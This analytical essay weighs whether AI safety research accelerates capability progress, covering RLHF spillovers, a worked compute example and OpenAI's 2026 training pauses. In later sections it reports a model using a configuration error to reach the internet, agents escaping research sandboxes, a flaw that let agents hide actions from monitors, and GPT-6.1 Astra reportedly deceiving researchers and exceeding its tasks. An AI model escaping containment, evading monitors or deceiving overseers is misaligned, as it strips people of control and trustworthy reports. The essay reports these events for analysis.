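The best-known example of safety work speeding capability progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model was more useful to the people asking, though it didn't necessarily know more. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success drew much more money into AI.

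Some researchers think safety work should avoid such spillovers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that attempts to make AI safer can make its dangers arrive sooner. For example, making models more truthful predictably makes them more capable in general. Since ordinary progress would improve some safety measures anyway, safety researchers should aim to improve safety by more than that progress would. Ren and colleagues apply the same standard when they object to safetywashing.

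*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a study of learning from human feedback, defends such research. It accepts that better reward models, which predict people's preferences in RLHF, could improve capabilities and hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. But developers can already train models on tasks that are easy to specify, so better feedback would help most with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. The work could therefore narrow the gap between how much AI can help with capabilities and how much it can help with safety, though the paper calls this outcome uncertain.

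Both sides accept that spillovers exist, but they disagree about what would have happened without the safety research. If capability researchers would soon have found RLHF themselves, safety researchers only slightly hastened its commercial benefits, and the field gained a tool for controlling models. But the acceleration could outweigh the gain in safety if nobody else would have found RLHF for years. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests judging research by its ratio of safety to capability, but nobody can yet calculate that ratio for RLHF because there is no common unit for safety.

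Safety research could also speed up capability progress by making people less worried about AI. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents methods for reading and controlling a model's internal states, acknowledges that progress of this kind may make people less concerned about deceptive AI. Developers or countries might then race harder.

Spillovers change the worked case. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability research compute. The original split then provides the equivalent of 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 51 points of capability research. Moving five points to safety from capability research lowers this to 45 + 0.2 × 10 = 47, while moving them from customers raises it to 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52.

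| Source of the extra safety compute | Change in pace, no spillover | Change in pace, spillover of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | −5% | −4% |
| Customers | 0 | +1% |

If the compute for safety work comes out of capability research, safety work slows immediate capability progress unless each unit of compute advances capabilities at least as much as it would have in capability research. If the compute would otherwise have served customers, any benefit to capabilities from safety work speeds up that progress. These are averages over many projects, and a single method as useful as RLHF could matter much more than the average project.

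Spillovers also make it harder to set rules in advance. Gan tested how much a regulator would lose by fixing the three shares before learning how safety research works. In the main case, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk if safety work did not advance capability, and up to 5.9 points if it did. With a spillover, each point of safety compute causes less delay and burdens customers less, so a regulator who had known about the spillover would have required more safety compute.

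### Pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 because of what its models had done or might be able to do:

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| July | Stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access |
| By 18 August | Pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
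| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Pauses reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |
| Late September | Cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The July measures followed the attack on Hugging Face. The August pause was also a response to early tests, which suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

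OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures. Experts told Forlini that the compute used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, tiny compared with the billions OpenAI spends on R&D compute each year. The lasting changes may cost more. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

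*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of some resources to safety, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason. While many Astra workloads were on hold, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. None of these accounts gives the amount of resources shifted.

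The direction of the staff changes is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved the work of its Preparedness team into the teams that build its models. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI had already closed its Mission Alignment team in February, and that it merged safety with research around the time its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

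Supporters of moving safety specialists into engineering teams argue that a separate risk team's warnings can be recorded and then ignored, while specialists who work beside the engineers can influence what they build. But those specialists may have less freedom to object when a release is due. Outsiders cannot tell whether such transfers increased or reduced safety work, since the same person may now do both safety and capability work.

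The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI resumed training after repairing the flaws and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), barring internet access. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

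OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, is the clearest case of a safety finding stopping a product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

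GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two months later. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it scored 5.2 percent higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded to the models' risk ratings by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters, so greater capability led to more spending on safety.

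Anthropic has also delayed some models and limited who could use them at first so that safety measures could keep pace, according to a statement in its prospectus cited by Gan. The company kept growing overall, and its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, in the year to mid-2026.

### Why the pauses don't measure the effect on pace

OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, too short to show up clearly in measures of capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a complete halt of that length would leave it about one point lower than it would otherwise have been. That is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI's pauses were only partial, so their expected effect is smaller.

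Release dates are just as hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra came out between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. If the newer model is also more capable, this gap overstates the loss. OpenAI has published no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra that would allow a comparison, and any improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra may come from methods or training unrelated to the pause.

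A pause in one kind of training also doesn't stop all progress. Staff can still test ideas in smaller runs, fix old problems or prepare the next large run, and some of that work will save time later. OpenAI lost less than 25 days if it only changed the order of its projects, but the loss could have continued after training resumed if engineers had to leave capability projects to rebuild security systems. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because OpenAI has not published how it used its staff and chips during the pauses.

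Security failures prompted much of the delay, so it would also be a mistake to attribute all of it to safety work. With weaker safeguards, OpenAI might have avoided the pauses and trained faster for a while. But it might also have suffered a worse attack and a much longer stoppage, in which case safety work would have sped up its progress.
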